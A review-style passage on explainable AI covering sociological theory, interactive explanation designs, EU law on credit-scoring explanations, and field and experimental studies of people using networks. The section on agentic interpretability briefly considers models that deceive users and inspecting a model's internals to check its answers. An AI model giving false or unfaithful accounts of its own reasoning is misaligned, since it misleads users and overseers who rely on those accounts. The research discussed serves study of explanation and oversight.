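Esposito does not discuss Fazi, but her argument conflicts with Fazi's premise that two parties can share an abstraction only if they have experience in common. If Luhmann is right, nobody shares an abstraction, however much experience they have in common, so a lack of common experience can't be what makes machines hard to explain. Fazi's later remark that people and chatbots exchange tokens but not necessarily meanings would also be true of conversations between people.

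Fazi could reply that something must keep these private thoughts coordinated. Esposito says that language and established forms of communication normally do this, and people learn them by growing up among other people. So Luhmann's theory also needs a common background, though it consists of conventions rather than experience. A language model has learned many of these conventions from human text. A network that classifies scans has learned none, so someone has to build another system to explain it.

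Fazi could also object that Esposito is answering a different question. Fazi asks whether people can represent a network's abstractions, and Esposito replies that an explanation need not represent them. Both could be right, in which case incommensurability would be real but would matter only to people who need the abstractions themselves, such as a grandmaster who wants to learn from AlphaZero or the engineer in the last example.

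### Building an explanation together

Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation as a Social Practice*, turned the idea of explanation as communication into a framework for designing AI systems. Esposito is one of the twenty authors, who also include linguists, psychologists and computer scientists. They object to treating an explanation as a finished product that one party delivers to another. A complete description of a system takes no account of who receives it. Many designers therefore fit explanations to a profile of the user's expertise, role or other traits, but a profile drawn up in advance misses how their understanding changes during the conversation. People also often discover what they want to know only by asking about something else.

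Rohlfing and colleagues describe two activities, monitoring and scaffolding, that let the explainer and the recipient build an explanation together. In monitoring, each watches for signs of what the other has understood. They cite a 2004 experiment by Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych in which pairs who could not monitor each other at all made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. Scaffolding, a term from research on how adults teach children, means giving temporary help with what the learner cannot quite do alone. The recipient can scaffold too, by supplying information the explainer lacks.

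A short exchange about the benefits form shows both activities. An applicant asks why the office rejected the form, and the system replies, "You claimed two allowances, and the scheme pays only one." The applicant writes, "But I only claimed the first one." The system answers, "The scanner found marks in both boxes. Could one of them be a mistake?" The applicant looks at a copy and writes, "There's a coffee stain on the second box." The system says, "Then the scanner probably read the stain as a tick. You can send a clean form or ask a clerk to correct this one."

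The applicant asked about a rule and ended up learning about a scanner. This explanation could not have been planned, because the system had no information about the stain and the applicant did not know what the scanner had recorded.

Rohlfing and colleagues describe such exchanges with a few symbols. C_EE[t] is what the recipient (the "explainee", EE) understands at time t. The explainer (ER) cannot observe this directly, so it has to form an estimate, M_ER(C_EE[t]), from what the recipient says and does. G_ER[t] is what the explainer wants the recipient to understand. The explainer then acts to reduce the difference between the two:

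Δ(G_ER[t], M_ER(C_EE[t]))

At the start, the system's goal is for the applicant to know the rule, and it estimates that the applicant doesn't. The reply "But I only claimed the first one" changes both the goal and the estimate. The applicant now seems to be missing a fact about the scan, so explaining that fact becomes the goal. Rohlfing and colleagues leave open how a machine should calculate the difference between its goal and its estimate, or revise its goal. They acknowledge that little research exists on which kinds of scaffolding work in explanatory conversations.

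Rohlfing and colleagues also treat each exchange as part of a wider social practice. Explanations tend to follow a known sequence in which the parties establish that a topic matters, settle what needs explaining, explain it, close the matter and move on. The explainer is expected to adapt, and the recipient eventually comes under pressure to show that they have understood. People sometimes respond by saying "I see" when they don't, which makes monitoring their understanding less reliable. The pressure may be weaker with machines. Rohlfing and colleagues cite a study in which students asked more questions when they learned with a robot than with a human teacher.

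The formula compares the explainer's goal with the explainer's estimate of what the recipient understands. A more serious limitation is that this difference can shrink to zero while both parties are wrong about the network. The framework includes the explainer's own understanding of the subject, C_ER, but has no term for whether that understanding is correct. Leaving this out is reasonable when a mechanic explains an engine, but less reasonable when a language model explains its own arithmetic, as Claude's account of carrying the 1 showed.

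### What the photocopier could detect

Monitoring is also much harder for a machine than for a person. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman found this in the 1980s at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where she studied a large photocopier with a computerised help system (*Plans and Situated Actions*, 1987). The user first answered on-screen questions about the job, such as whether the original was a bound book and whether the copies should be double-sided. The system then chose a plan that fitted the answers and displayed the instructions one step at a time.

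Suchman filmed people using the copier for the first time. They worked in pairs because two people doing an unfamiliar job together tend to talk about what they think is happening. She then set out each session in columns. One column held everything the users said and did that the machine could not detect, and another held the actions it could detect. Further columns held what the machine displayed and the designers' reasons for displaying it.

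The machine had access to only a small fraction of what the users were doing. It could detect events such as a button press or an opened cover, but not the users reading an instruction aloud, arguing about what it meant or pointing at the wrong part of the copier.

This led to misunderstandings in both directions. Sometimes the users had done nothing wrong but took the next display as a sign that they had. A repeated instruction, for instance, could mean either that they should repeat the step for the next page or that their first attempt had failed. At other times they had made a mistake, but the actions the machine could detect were the same as if they had done everything correctly, so it continued with its plan. They discovered the problem several steps later.

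A chatbot has access to more than the copier did because users can type what puzzles them, but it usually receives only what they choose to share. In the benefits example, the system found the real problem because the applicant objected. An applicant who typed "OK, thanks" and gave up would have left the same record as one who had really claimed two allowances and now understood the rule. Designers who judge explanations by how conversations end could count both as successes.

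### Models that teach their users

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should teach people about itself. They contrast this approach, which they call agentic interpretability, with "inspective" methods, which open a network up and examine its parts. In agentic interpretability, the model converses with the user over several turns, tracks what the user knows and misunderstands, and offers help without being asked. The user should end up with a better mental model of the machine, which lets them reason about what it will do.

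They illustrate the idea with an imagined version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, and then set puzzles just beyond the player's ability. This applies scaffolding to machine concepts. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had no such help and could not ask why a bishop went to one square before another.

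Kim and colleagues present no experiment, but they suggest a way to test whether the teaching has worked. After the conversation, the person sees new pairs of inputs and outputs and predicts a property that the model assigns to each pair, such as whether it would rate the output as a good answer to the input. The researchers then compare these predictions with the model's actual ratings.

A prediction test is a better check than asking users whether they feel satisfied, because many false explanations would lead to wrong predictions. Some would still pass, though. Someone who wrongly believed that Claude adds by carrying the 1 would correctly predict that it answers 95 to 36 + 59, and would be right about most other sums too. People can therefore pass the test if they can anticipate a model's behaviour on the kinds of cases tested, even if they don't know how the model produces that behaviour.

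Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation is an inefficient way to reach a complete account and may miss important behaviour, especially if a model is trying to deceive the user. They therefore recommend inspective methods where the stakes are high. Their conversational approach depends on the model being cooperative, and they think it should be developed now, while most models are. Even a cooperative model may not know why it behaves as it does. They compare it to a native speaker who talks fluently but can't state the rules of grammar, and hope that a person's questions would help both sides work out the answer.

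The method is also hard to test because the user's replies are part of it. Two users will ask different questions, and small changes in wording can change the model's responses, so researchers will struggle to repeat a result or isolate its cause. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for users during development. They also suggest asking for a written summary at the end, so that others have something fixed to examine. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) also raises the problem of repeatability and adds that a model's account of its own limitations is especially likely to introduce errors.

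Researchers could depend less on what a model says about itself by inspecting it while they question it. Kim and colleagues imagine "open-model surgery", in which researchers alter a model's internal activity while asking it what has changed, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain operations. A deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers could see for themselves. Lindsey's experiments with injected thoughts already work somewhat like this, but even the best models usually failed to detect the thoughts, so a model's answers might often be uninformative.

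*KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) separates the language model that converses with the user from the model being explained. A user uploads a model and asks a question in ordinary language. One language model rephrases the question, a router passes it to a suitable interpretability tool, and the system turns the tool's output into an explanation with interactive graphics. The evidence therefore comes from measurements rather than from a model's description of itself. However, a language model still writes the final explanation and could misstate what the tool found.

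### Explanations that satisfy and are false

All these proposals have to deal with untrue explanations that people nonetheless understand, accept and can use in conversation. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that their income was too low, when the model rejected them because of their address. The applicant understands the reason, disputes it and sends in payslips. By Esposito's criterion, the explanation has succeeded because the applicant could respond and object. But the objection is wasted, since income had nothing to do with the decision.

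Esposito's own account of what explanations are for gives her a better answer than the dispute over a double standard. She wants explanations to let people "explore, verify, contest what the machine has done". Nobody can verify a decision using a false account of it, so her aims require more faithfulness than her criterion does, though still much less than full transparency. The explanation has to be right about which facts affected the result and how the result would have changed if those facts had been different.

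Esposito also concedes that a successful explanation does not ensure that people will use the machine's results well, only that they can make sense of what the machine communicates. She assigns the question of good use to the separate field of responsible AI. A doctor may find this division hard to accept, because doctors ask why a network flagged a scan in order to decide what to do for the patient.

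The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt would ask about an earlier stage. According to *Hildebrandt publishes on Qualification and Quantification in Machine Learning*, a summary from the law and computing research project COHUBICOL, her central idea is that every count depends on a prior decision about what to count. Before a lender can train a network to predict who will default, someone has to decide what a default is. If a customer withheld a payment because the goods never arrived, the label "defaulted" treats a dispute as a failure to pay, and the network will learn from that label. Hildebrandt thinks explanations should address such decisions instead of mapping the network's internal operations. She also suggests that people investigate cases that fit the categories badly instead of discarding them as errors.

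This approach avoids Fazi's problem, because people made the decisions about labels and can discuss them in ordinary language. Those decisions may also matter more to an applicant than anything in the hidden layers. But they cannot explain why a network treated two applicants with similar records differently. They also explain less of what a language model learns, because its developers chose the training text but nobody chose labels for most of it.

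A different criticism concerns whom explanations serve. In *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?*, Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) argue that research on explainable AI shields the rest of the field. They suggest that it absorbs outside criticism and demands, while the people who build the most powerful models carry on with little disturbance. Their analysis draws on more than 16,000 scientific publications and appeared on the website of the research laboratory of CNIL, France's data protection authority.

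Researchers found that nearly 60% of the 100 most cited authors on explainable AI had published nothing on deep learning before they entered the field. Only ten of the 100 most cited authors in AI generally appeared in their collection of papers on explainability. Literature reviews make up at least five times as large a share of the field's papers as they do in comparable computer science topics, and the reviews disagree about how to classify the methods. New methods continue to appear even though research has shown that some popular ones may do no better than chance at revealing what influences a model.

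These figures support the claim that the people who build models are different from the people who explain them. They are weaker evidence that the explanations protect the builders. A young field that attracts doctors, lawyers and engineers might produce many reviews because newcomers need them. Berkouk and colleagues offer the shield as a hypothesis and say it does not describe anyone's conscious strategy. Researchers could test it by checking whether regulators or customers drop their objections once a company supplies explanations, and whether they do so even when the explanations are poor.

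The hypothesis is still a useful warning about criteria based on communication. A company may be content with any explanation that ends a complaint. If designers measure success by whether users feel they understand, they will reward the explanations that best protect the company from complaints.

### What European law requires

European courts have had to decide what counts as an adequate explanation. In one case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked for "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to automated decisions to receive.

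According to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the firm told the customer that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough to show how the firm had arrived at the score. The firm supplied nothing more, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and the customer went to court again.

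The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum the firm should disclose: the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to the customer for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after, so that the customer could check the explanation. The court had reason to want this check, because the information the firm had given the customer indicated very good credit, yet the firm had actually assessed the same person as unable to pay €10 a month. The court saw clear signs that the explanation did not match the facts.

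In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that a person may require a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, as quoted by the German data protection site datenschutz notizen. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must be able to understand which of their data the firm used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, and according to the Swiss banking law centre CDBF, neither is a detailed description of every stage of the process. The Court suggested that a firm might instead explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

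The Court agrees with Esposito that an explanation must suit the person who receives it, and that revealing the system's inner workings does not achieve this. But it also requires the explanation to describe the procedure "actually applied", a condition her criterion lacks. An explanation that the customer understood and could object to would still fail if it described a procedure the firm had not used.

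The ruling assumes that a decision has a short, intelligible and true explanation, which Fazi doubts for deep networks. The suggestion about different data offers a way around this difficulty, because a firm can rerun the model with changed data and see whether the result changes, without identifying any internal features. But an accurate answer can still be selective. If either a higher income or a different address would have changed the result, a firm might prefer to mention only the income.

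It therefore matters who can check the explanation. A firm that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to a supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to information that involves trade secrets. Esposito describes an exchange between a user and a machine, but here a third party can compare what the firm told the customer with what the firm did.

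Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right. People significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems may ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That organisation, not the model's developer, must provide the explanation. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a compliance guide from Agent Liability EU, points out that the article covers decisions in which a person took part, while the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those made without one. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that assess people's creditworthiness, according to the industry federation Leaseurope.

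Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. According to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will now apply to systems such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so by that account the right to an explanation keeps its original date. But the rules defining which systems are high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, and a lender could argue that nobody can use the right until those rules apply. Until that is settled, someone refused credit by a fully automated system has a firmer claim under the GDPR.

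## What studies of people working with networks show

Firms also want explanations of their own systems, even when no court orders them. In *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, Borch and Min (2022) studied a trading firm trying to explain its deep network's predictions. They found that the work involved both anthropomorphism, which means treating something that isn't a person in human terms, and technomorphism, which means treating people in machine terms. In an invented example, a trader might ask what the network "expects" of the market, as if it were a colleague, and then try to view the market only as the columns of numbers the network receives, ignoring the companies and news behind them.

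Borch and Min draw on the idea of companionship between species to describe the firm's effort as an example of human–machine companionship. A shepherd can't smell what a sheepdog smells, and the dog doesn't know why the shepherd wants the sheep in another field, but each learns to respond to the other. On this view, people can work with a network even if its abstractions and theirs have no common measure. Esposito similarly claims that communication doesn't require shared thoughts.

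The comparison with dogs may overstate how much a network has in common with people. Dogs and people both get hungry, tired and frightened, and breeders have long selected dogs that work well with people. A trading network has no needs, and its developers select it for its predictions. A shepherd can also rely on a dog without being able to explain its behaviour. Calling a network a companion therefore describes how people get along with it, but doesn't show whether their explanation of it is true.

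### Ten good years and no explanation

A larger study, *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021), shows why people in finance want explanations. It draws on interviews with 182 people in hedge funds, trading firms, banks, exchanges and regulatory bodies between late 2017 and late 2020. Of these, 45 were using or had used machine learning for investment, trading or risk management. Hansen and Borch conclude that machine learning reduces uncertainty about the market but adds "critical model uncertainty", meaning that people cannot explain how or why a model reaches its predictions.

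One large European bank provides an example of the reduction. Its clearing division settles clients' trades, lends them money for their positions, and asks for collateral in case they lose. Conventional statistical models estimate how much a client could lose by the next day, but they would not detect a fault in a client's trading program. A small team therefore built a neural network to pick out trades unlike the client's earlier ones. The head of the team gave the example of a client who normally makes one trade a second and suddenly makes ten thousand. The bank would then phone the client to ask whether something was wrong or the strategy had changed.

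The network only has to show the bank's staff which trades to look at. They don't need to know exactly why it picked out those trades, because the client can explain them.

A quant (someone who builds mathematical models for investors) at a large British hedge fund described a model that had done well for ten years in backtests, which apply a strategy to past market data to see how it would have performed. The quant called it "the best we had ever done", but senior managers refused to trade on it because nobody could explain where its predictions came from. Hansen and Borch also cite reports that two of the world's largest asset managers, Man Group and BlackRock, had shelved models they found too opaque.

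The refusal may look overcautious, but a good backtest can be weak evidence. Suppose that a worthless strategy has an even chance of making money in any given year. Its chance of ten good years in a row is

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

If a team tries 1,000 independent strategies of this kind, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is

1 − (1,023/1,024)^1,000 ≈ 0.62

A team that keeps only its best result can easily end up with a lucky one. Of the 45 machine-learning users, 12 raised the related danger of overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns in its training data. Modellers check for overfitting by testing a model on data it has not seen, but if they try enough models on the same test data, one will fit that data by chance too.

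An explanation provides a different check, because someone who knows why a strategy makes money can ask whether the reason will still hold next year, or in a crisis unlike anything in the data. A quant at an American hedge fund said that simple linear models would always be around because they are intuitive, whereas nobody can keep track of a network with ten or more layers. The check works only if the explanation is faithful, and the British managers would have been no safer if they had accepted a plausible but false one. Hansen and Borch do not report whether the rejected model would have made money.

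Hansen and Borch take the word "critical" from the sociologist Laurent Thévenot, whose example is a blood donor. Giving blood is neither a market transaction nor simply an act of sympathy, and Thévenot wrote that people in such situations are torn between "incommensurable rationales". Hansen and Borch think networks cause a deeper problem, because people may have no rationale at all to offer for a prediction. They add that networks also affect power within a firm. Whoever condenses evidence for an organisation shapes its decisions, since everyone else sees only the conclusion. When a network condenses the evidence, some of that power moves to the network, and the managers who refused the model kept that power for themselves.

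*The virtue of simplicity* (Hansen, 2020) reports that the quants interviewed feel they understand a model when they grasp its basic logic and can interpret its output, and do not expect to follow every calculation. They favour simple models partly because these are easier to understand and control. This preference sidesteps incommensurability, if it exists, because they don't use the networks that might exhibit it. Hansen and Borch also mention a smaller number of firms that have committed entirely to complex models.

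*Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading* (Borch, 2022) uses 213 interviews to compare trading systems that follow human-written rules with systems that generate their own. People did not understand how and why the system produced its trading rules for some of the self-generated strategies. The resulting risks are greatest when markets change dramatically. Borch relates this to an old problem of delegation, in which the party making the decisions knows more than the party who bears the consequences, or has different goals.

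Borch (2026) develops this work at book length in *Trading Beyond Understanding*, drawing on over a decade of fieldwork and, according to the University of Copenhagen, more than 200 interviews. Borch calls the systems "trading automatons" because they learn from markets and act partly on their own, and says they are becoming harder to understand, even for their designers. After a sudden fall in prices, a regulator could therefore force a firm to disclose its code and data and still not learn why its system had sold, because nobody at the firm might know.

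### Radiologists and unexplained marks

The hedge fund's managers could reject a model outright, but radiologists at one American teaching hospital already had AI tools and had to decide what to do with the results for each patient. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) followed 40 of these radiologists in three departments. The researchers spent more than 500 hours over ten months watching radiologists work and recorded over 1,000 diagnoses.

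All three departments used neural networks that had performed well in published tests, but none of the tools provided explanations for their results. The radiologists made their own judgement before looking at the tool's result. The two differed in most cases, which usually made the radiologists less certain because they couldn't tell what the difference was based on.

Only the chest radiologists, who were looking for lung cancer, regularly used the results in their final diagnoses. Their tool drew circles on a CT scan, a stack of images that together show the body in three dimensions. Each circle marked a possible nodule, a small lump that may be cancerous. The radiologists zoomed in on the spot, adjusted the contrast, compared it with earlier scans and scrolled through the neighbouring images, where a blood vessel would continue but a nodule would stop abruptly. One radiologist checked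 three circles in places he had not marked himself, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues call such checks "AI interrogation practices".

The breast radiologists typically examined more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. They usually glanced at the tool's extra marks and dismissed them because they had learned from experience that many were on harmless tissue. Their hardest task was deciding whether an abnormality was malignant, and an unexplained mark did little to help.

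The paediatric radiologists assessed children's bone age by comparing an x-ray of the hand with a book of reference images, one for each year of age. Their tool gave results such as "11 years 8 months". They did not know how it could be so precise, had only the same x-ray and book to check it against, and rarely changed their minds.

The two ways of stating a bone age are commensurable in the original, geometrical sense, because a month fits exactly twelve times into a year. A result of 11 years and 8 months lies two-thirds of the way between the references for 11 and 12. The radiologists could place the result exactly on their own scale but couldn't use it, because they didn't know what in the x-ray supported the extra eight months. They wondered, for example, whether the tool relied on the wrist bones, which some of them gave little weight. Lebovitz and colleagues later learned that the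 tool's algorithm could have produced maps of the areas that mattered most, which would have answered at least one of the radiologists' questions, but the hospital's version did not include them.

The chest radiologists checked the network's findings by examining the patient's tissue, and never found out why the network had circled a particular spot. Mathematicians can likewise check a proof found by AI without understanding the system that produced it. But a radiologist can do this only if there is something to inspect. When the tool circled nothing, the chest radiologists felt relieved and more confident that the patient had no nodules, although they had no marked spot to examine.

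When two radiologists disagree, they can question each other and build on their shared training. Lebovitz and colleagues write that "no common ground or shared field exists" with AI tools as currently designed. This resembles Fazi's premise about common experience, but they blame the design of the tools and call for better ones. Their chest radiologists also managed without this common ground, because they were at least looking at the same scan the network had analyzed.

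The study cannot show which difference between the departments mattered most. The chest radiologists had richer images than the paediatric radiologists, and the breast radiologists were under extreme time pressure. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that both factors matter, as does whether a tool reduces doctors' uncertainty. The researchers also lacked the long-term health records needed to tell whose judgements were right, so the breast radiologists may have been correct to ignore their tool.

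*Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that medical AI should let doctors understand how it reaches its recommendations, so that they can decide whether to keep or change their own judgements and improve their practice. The chest radiologists got part of this benefit although the tool gave no reasons, since some of its circles led them to nodules they had missed.

### Explaining what people do with a model

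Many of the reasons a tool does or doesn't affect a diagnosis lie outside the network. *Explaining Machine Learning Practice* (Gutierrez Lopez and Halford, 2024) seeks to explain the web of activities through which people build and use models. Gutierrez Lopez and Halford think models are too complex to be a good starting point. In fieldwork with a large financial services company, they found an "ecology" of explanations involving many people and systems. In their view, explainable AI will always be partial and limited, but it is valuable because it establishes that organisations must explain decisions that involve machine learning.

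A researcher taking this approach at the hospital would ask who bought the bone-age tool without its maps and who decided that a mammogram should take three minutes. The answers might explain why a mark made no difference to a patient's diagnosis, which the network's weights could not explain. But they would not explain why the network marked one spot and ignored another that looked identical, which one breast radiologist wanted to know. The answers to Hildebrandt's questions about labels would not explain that either.

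*Pixels and Weights* (Engdahl, 2025) studied laboratories that develop computer vision and found that models remained opaque to researchers but became meaningful through "shared interpretive work". Researchers in a laboratory can agree on an interpretation that is wrong, so someone still has to test it against the model.

### Do explanations help people notice mistakes?

Experiments can test whether explanations help people tell right outputs from wrong ones or only make them more willing to accept both. Researchers can choose cases with known answers and randomly assign who sees an explanation. In field studies, they often can't tell whether the people they watch are right.

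In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing functions", ways of making people think before they accept an AI system's advice. According to *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), these measures reduced over-reliance, which is researchers' term for accepting wrong advice.

He and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 306 people. Each person judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using eleven facts such as income and credit history. They made a first decision alone, saw the prediction of an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their answer. One group got no explanation of the prediction. A second group had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including the importance of each fact and the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. Two more groups got these explanations from a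 scripted chatbot, which for one of the groups also steered people back to the facts behind their own first decision. The last group could ask a chatbot based on the language model GPT-4 any question.

There were only two possible answers, so whenever a person and the AI system disagreed, exactly one of them was right. This makes it possible to separate useful switches from harmful ones:

useful switching rate = (wrong first answers changed to match the AI) / (all disagreements in which the AI was right)

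harmful switching rate = (right first answers changed to match the AI) / (all disagreements in which the AI was wrong)

An explanation that helps people recognise mistakes should raise the useful rate, lower the harmful one, or both. He et al. report how often people kept a right answer, so the harmful rate is 100% minus that figure.

| Explanation | Correct final answers | Agreement with the AI | Useful switching | Harmful switching |
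|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 74% | 35% | 43% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 50% | 71% |
| Scripted chatbot | 67% | 89% | 60% | 77% |
| Scripted chatbot with steering | 64% | 85% | 52% | 74% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 89% | 48% | 89% |

All four kinds of explanation made people agree with the AI system more often and significantly increased harmful switching. Useful switching rose too, but the increase was statistically significant only for the plain scripted chatbot. The gains and losses largely cancelled out, and final accuracy did not differ significantly. Every group scored below the 70% it would have reached by always accepting the AI system's answer. The switching rates are rough, because the system was wrong about only three of the ten applicants and many people would have disagreed with it on fewer than three of those.

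The GPT-4 group spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 minutes for the group without explanations, and had the highest rate of harmful switching. It was also worse at identifying the facts that mattered most to the AI system than the other groups with explanations. He and colleagues suggest that fluent conversation gave people an "illusion of explanatory depth", the feeling of understanding something better than they do. A newer model might explain the predictions more accurately, but it would also be more fluent, which could make the illusion stronger if He and colleagues are right.

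He and colleagues write in their abstract that conversation gave people a better understanding of the system than the dashboard did, but their own test of that hypothesis found no support for it. An earlier system, TalkToModel, had more encouraging results in 2023. Most participants preferred it, and it helped them answer questions about a model, though people can learn to do that without learning when to distrust the model.

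### A chatbot against a fixed page of answers

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot experiment with a model that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the season. They deliberately trained it on too little data, so it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in strong winds. All 42 participants saw graphs of how each factor raised or lowered the prediction. Some could also question a chatbot about the model, while the others could consult a fixed list of questions and answers.

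Participants practised on 16 cases and saw the true number of rentals after each one. They then predicted new cases without feedback or help. Their predictions were off by 99 bicycles on average, whereas the model's were off by 121. The type of help made no significant difference:

| Measure | Chatbot | Fixed answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predictions | 101 | 98 | 121 for the model |
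| Questions about how the model works | 50% correct | 47% correct | 20% by guessing |
| Questions about where it goes wrong | 34% correct | 31% correct | 17% by guessing |

The pilot had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate benefit from conversation. It also had no group without help, so it can't show that the chatbot or the fixed answers improved anyone's predictions. Kruschel and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have corrected the model simply because they knew that few people cycle in a gale. Even so, after more than an hour on the study, people still got about half the questions about the model wrong, although it was of a type designed to be readable.

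### Learning from the right answers

The results of single experiments depend on the task, so researchers also combine them. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) analysed 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between set options. People did better with an AI system and explanations than with no help (4,589 participants), but explanations added only a little to what people achieved with the AI system's answers alone (7,706 participants). The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger benefits, so even the small average gain from explanations may be an overestimate.

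Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, offer a possible reason why explanations help so little. They reanalysed 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, who had found that people and AI systems together did worse on average than whichever of them was better alone. The measure is Hedges' g, which, apart from a small correction, is

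g = (average performance of people with AI − average performance of the better one alone) / standard deviation

In studies where people saw explanations but never learned the right answers, the estimate was −0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11), which means that adding the weaker partner lowered performance by about a third of the usual spread in scores. When people also learned the right answer after each case, the estimate was +0.30 (95% interval −0.18 to 0.48). The second interval includes zero, so the combination may not beat the better partner, but the difference between the two estimates is large.

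Feedback could help people learn which explanations tend to accompany wrong predictions. A loan officer who learns how each loan turned out, for example, may notice that the AI system tends to be wrong when a short credit history is prominent in its explanation. Without feedback, explanations of wrong predictions look much like explanations of right ones. But only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none assigned it at random, so something else about those ten studies could account for the difference. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary the feedback.

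If they are right, working conditions may matter as much as the explanations themselves. Traders soon learn whether a prediction made money, although luck makes any single result hard to interpret. A radiologist who dismisses a mark on a mammogram may not learn for years whether it was cancer, and often never does. Such doctors badly need good explanations but have few chances to learn which ones to trust.

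### Coping or sharing concepts

Experiments can show that an explanation caused people to abandon right answers, and how often. Field researchers could not have established this at the hospital, where nobody knew the right answers in time. But participants in the loan experiment couldn't respond to opacity as people at work do. They couldn't refuse to use the system, as the hedge fund's managers did, phone a client, or ask for an earlier scan. Field studies reveal these options, as well as obstacles that experimenters might not think to include, such as a three-minute limit or a tool that an organisation installed without its maps. Suchman's films of people using a photocopier similarly recorded what the designers had not planned for.

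Fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI test their explanations with people, according to a 2025 review by Ashley Suh and colleagues that Kruschel and colleagues cite. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a systematic review, describes the research connecting explanations, people's perceptions and real-world outcomes as "conceptually fragmented".

Most of this evidence concerns how people cope with networks, and is little help in determining whether human and machine reasoning share a common measure. Quants who prefer simple models never have to find out whether they could understand a complex one. When chest radiologists confirm that a spot circled by a network is a nodule, they use a concept they already had, but the network may have circled it because of some other property that nodules usually share.

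The experiments with loans and bicycles don't test incommensurability either, because the explanations used terms people already knew, such as income, credit history, wind and temperature. People still accepted wrong predictions, so even a perfect translation of a network's features into English would not guarantee that doctors or loan officers used its results well.

The AlphaZero study came closer to the question because it tested whether grandmasters could apply what a network had learned to new positions. Researchers could run a similar test at a hospital by asking radiologists who had used a tool for years to predict where it would place its marks on new scans, and scoring only the places where the tool and most radiologists disagree. Radiologists who succeeded would have learned something about how the network sorts tissue, even if they had no name for it. Fazi's explanation could account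 for a failure, but so could a lack of time or feedback.
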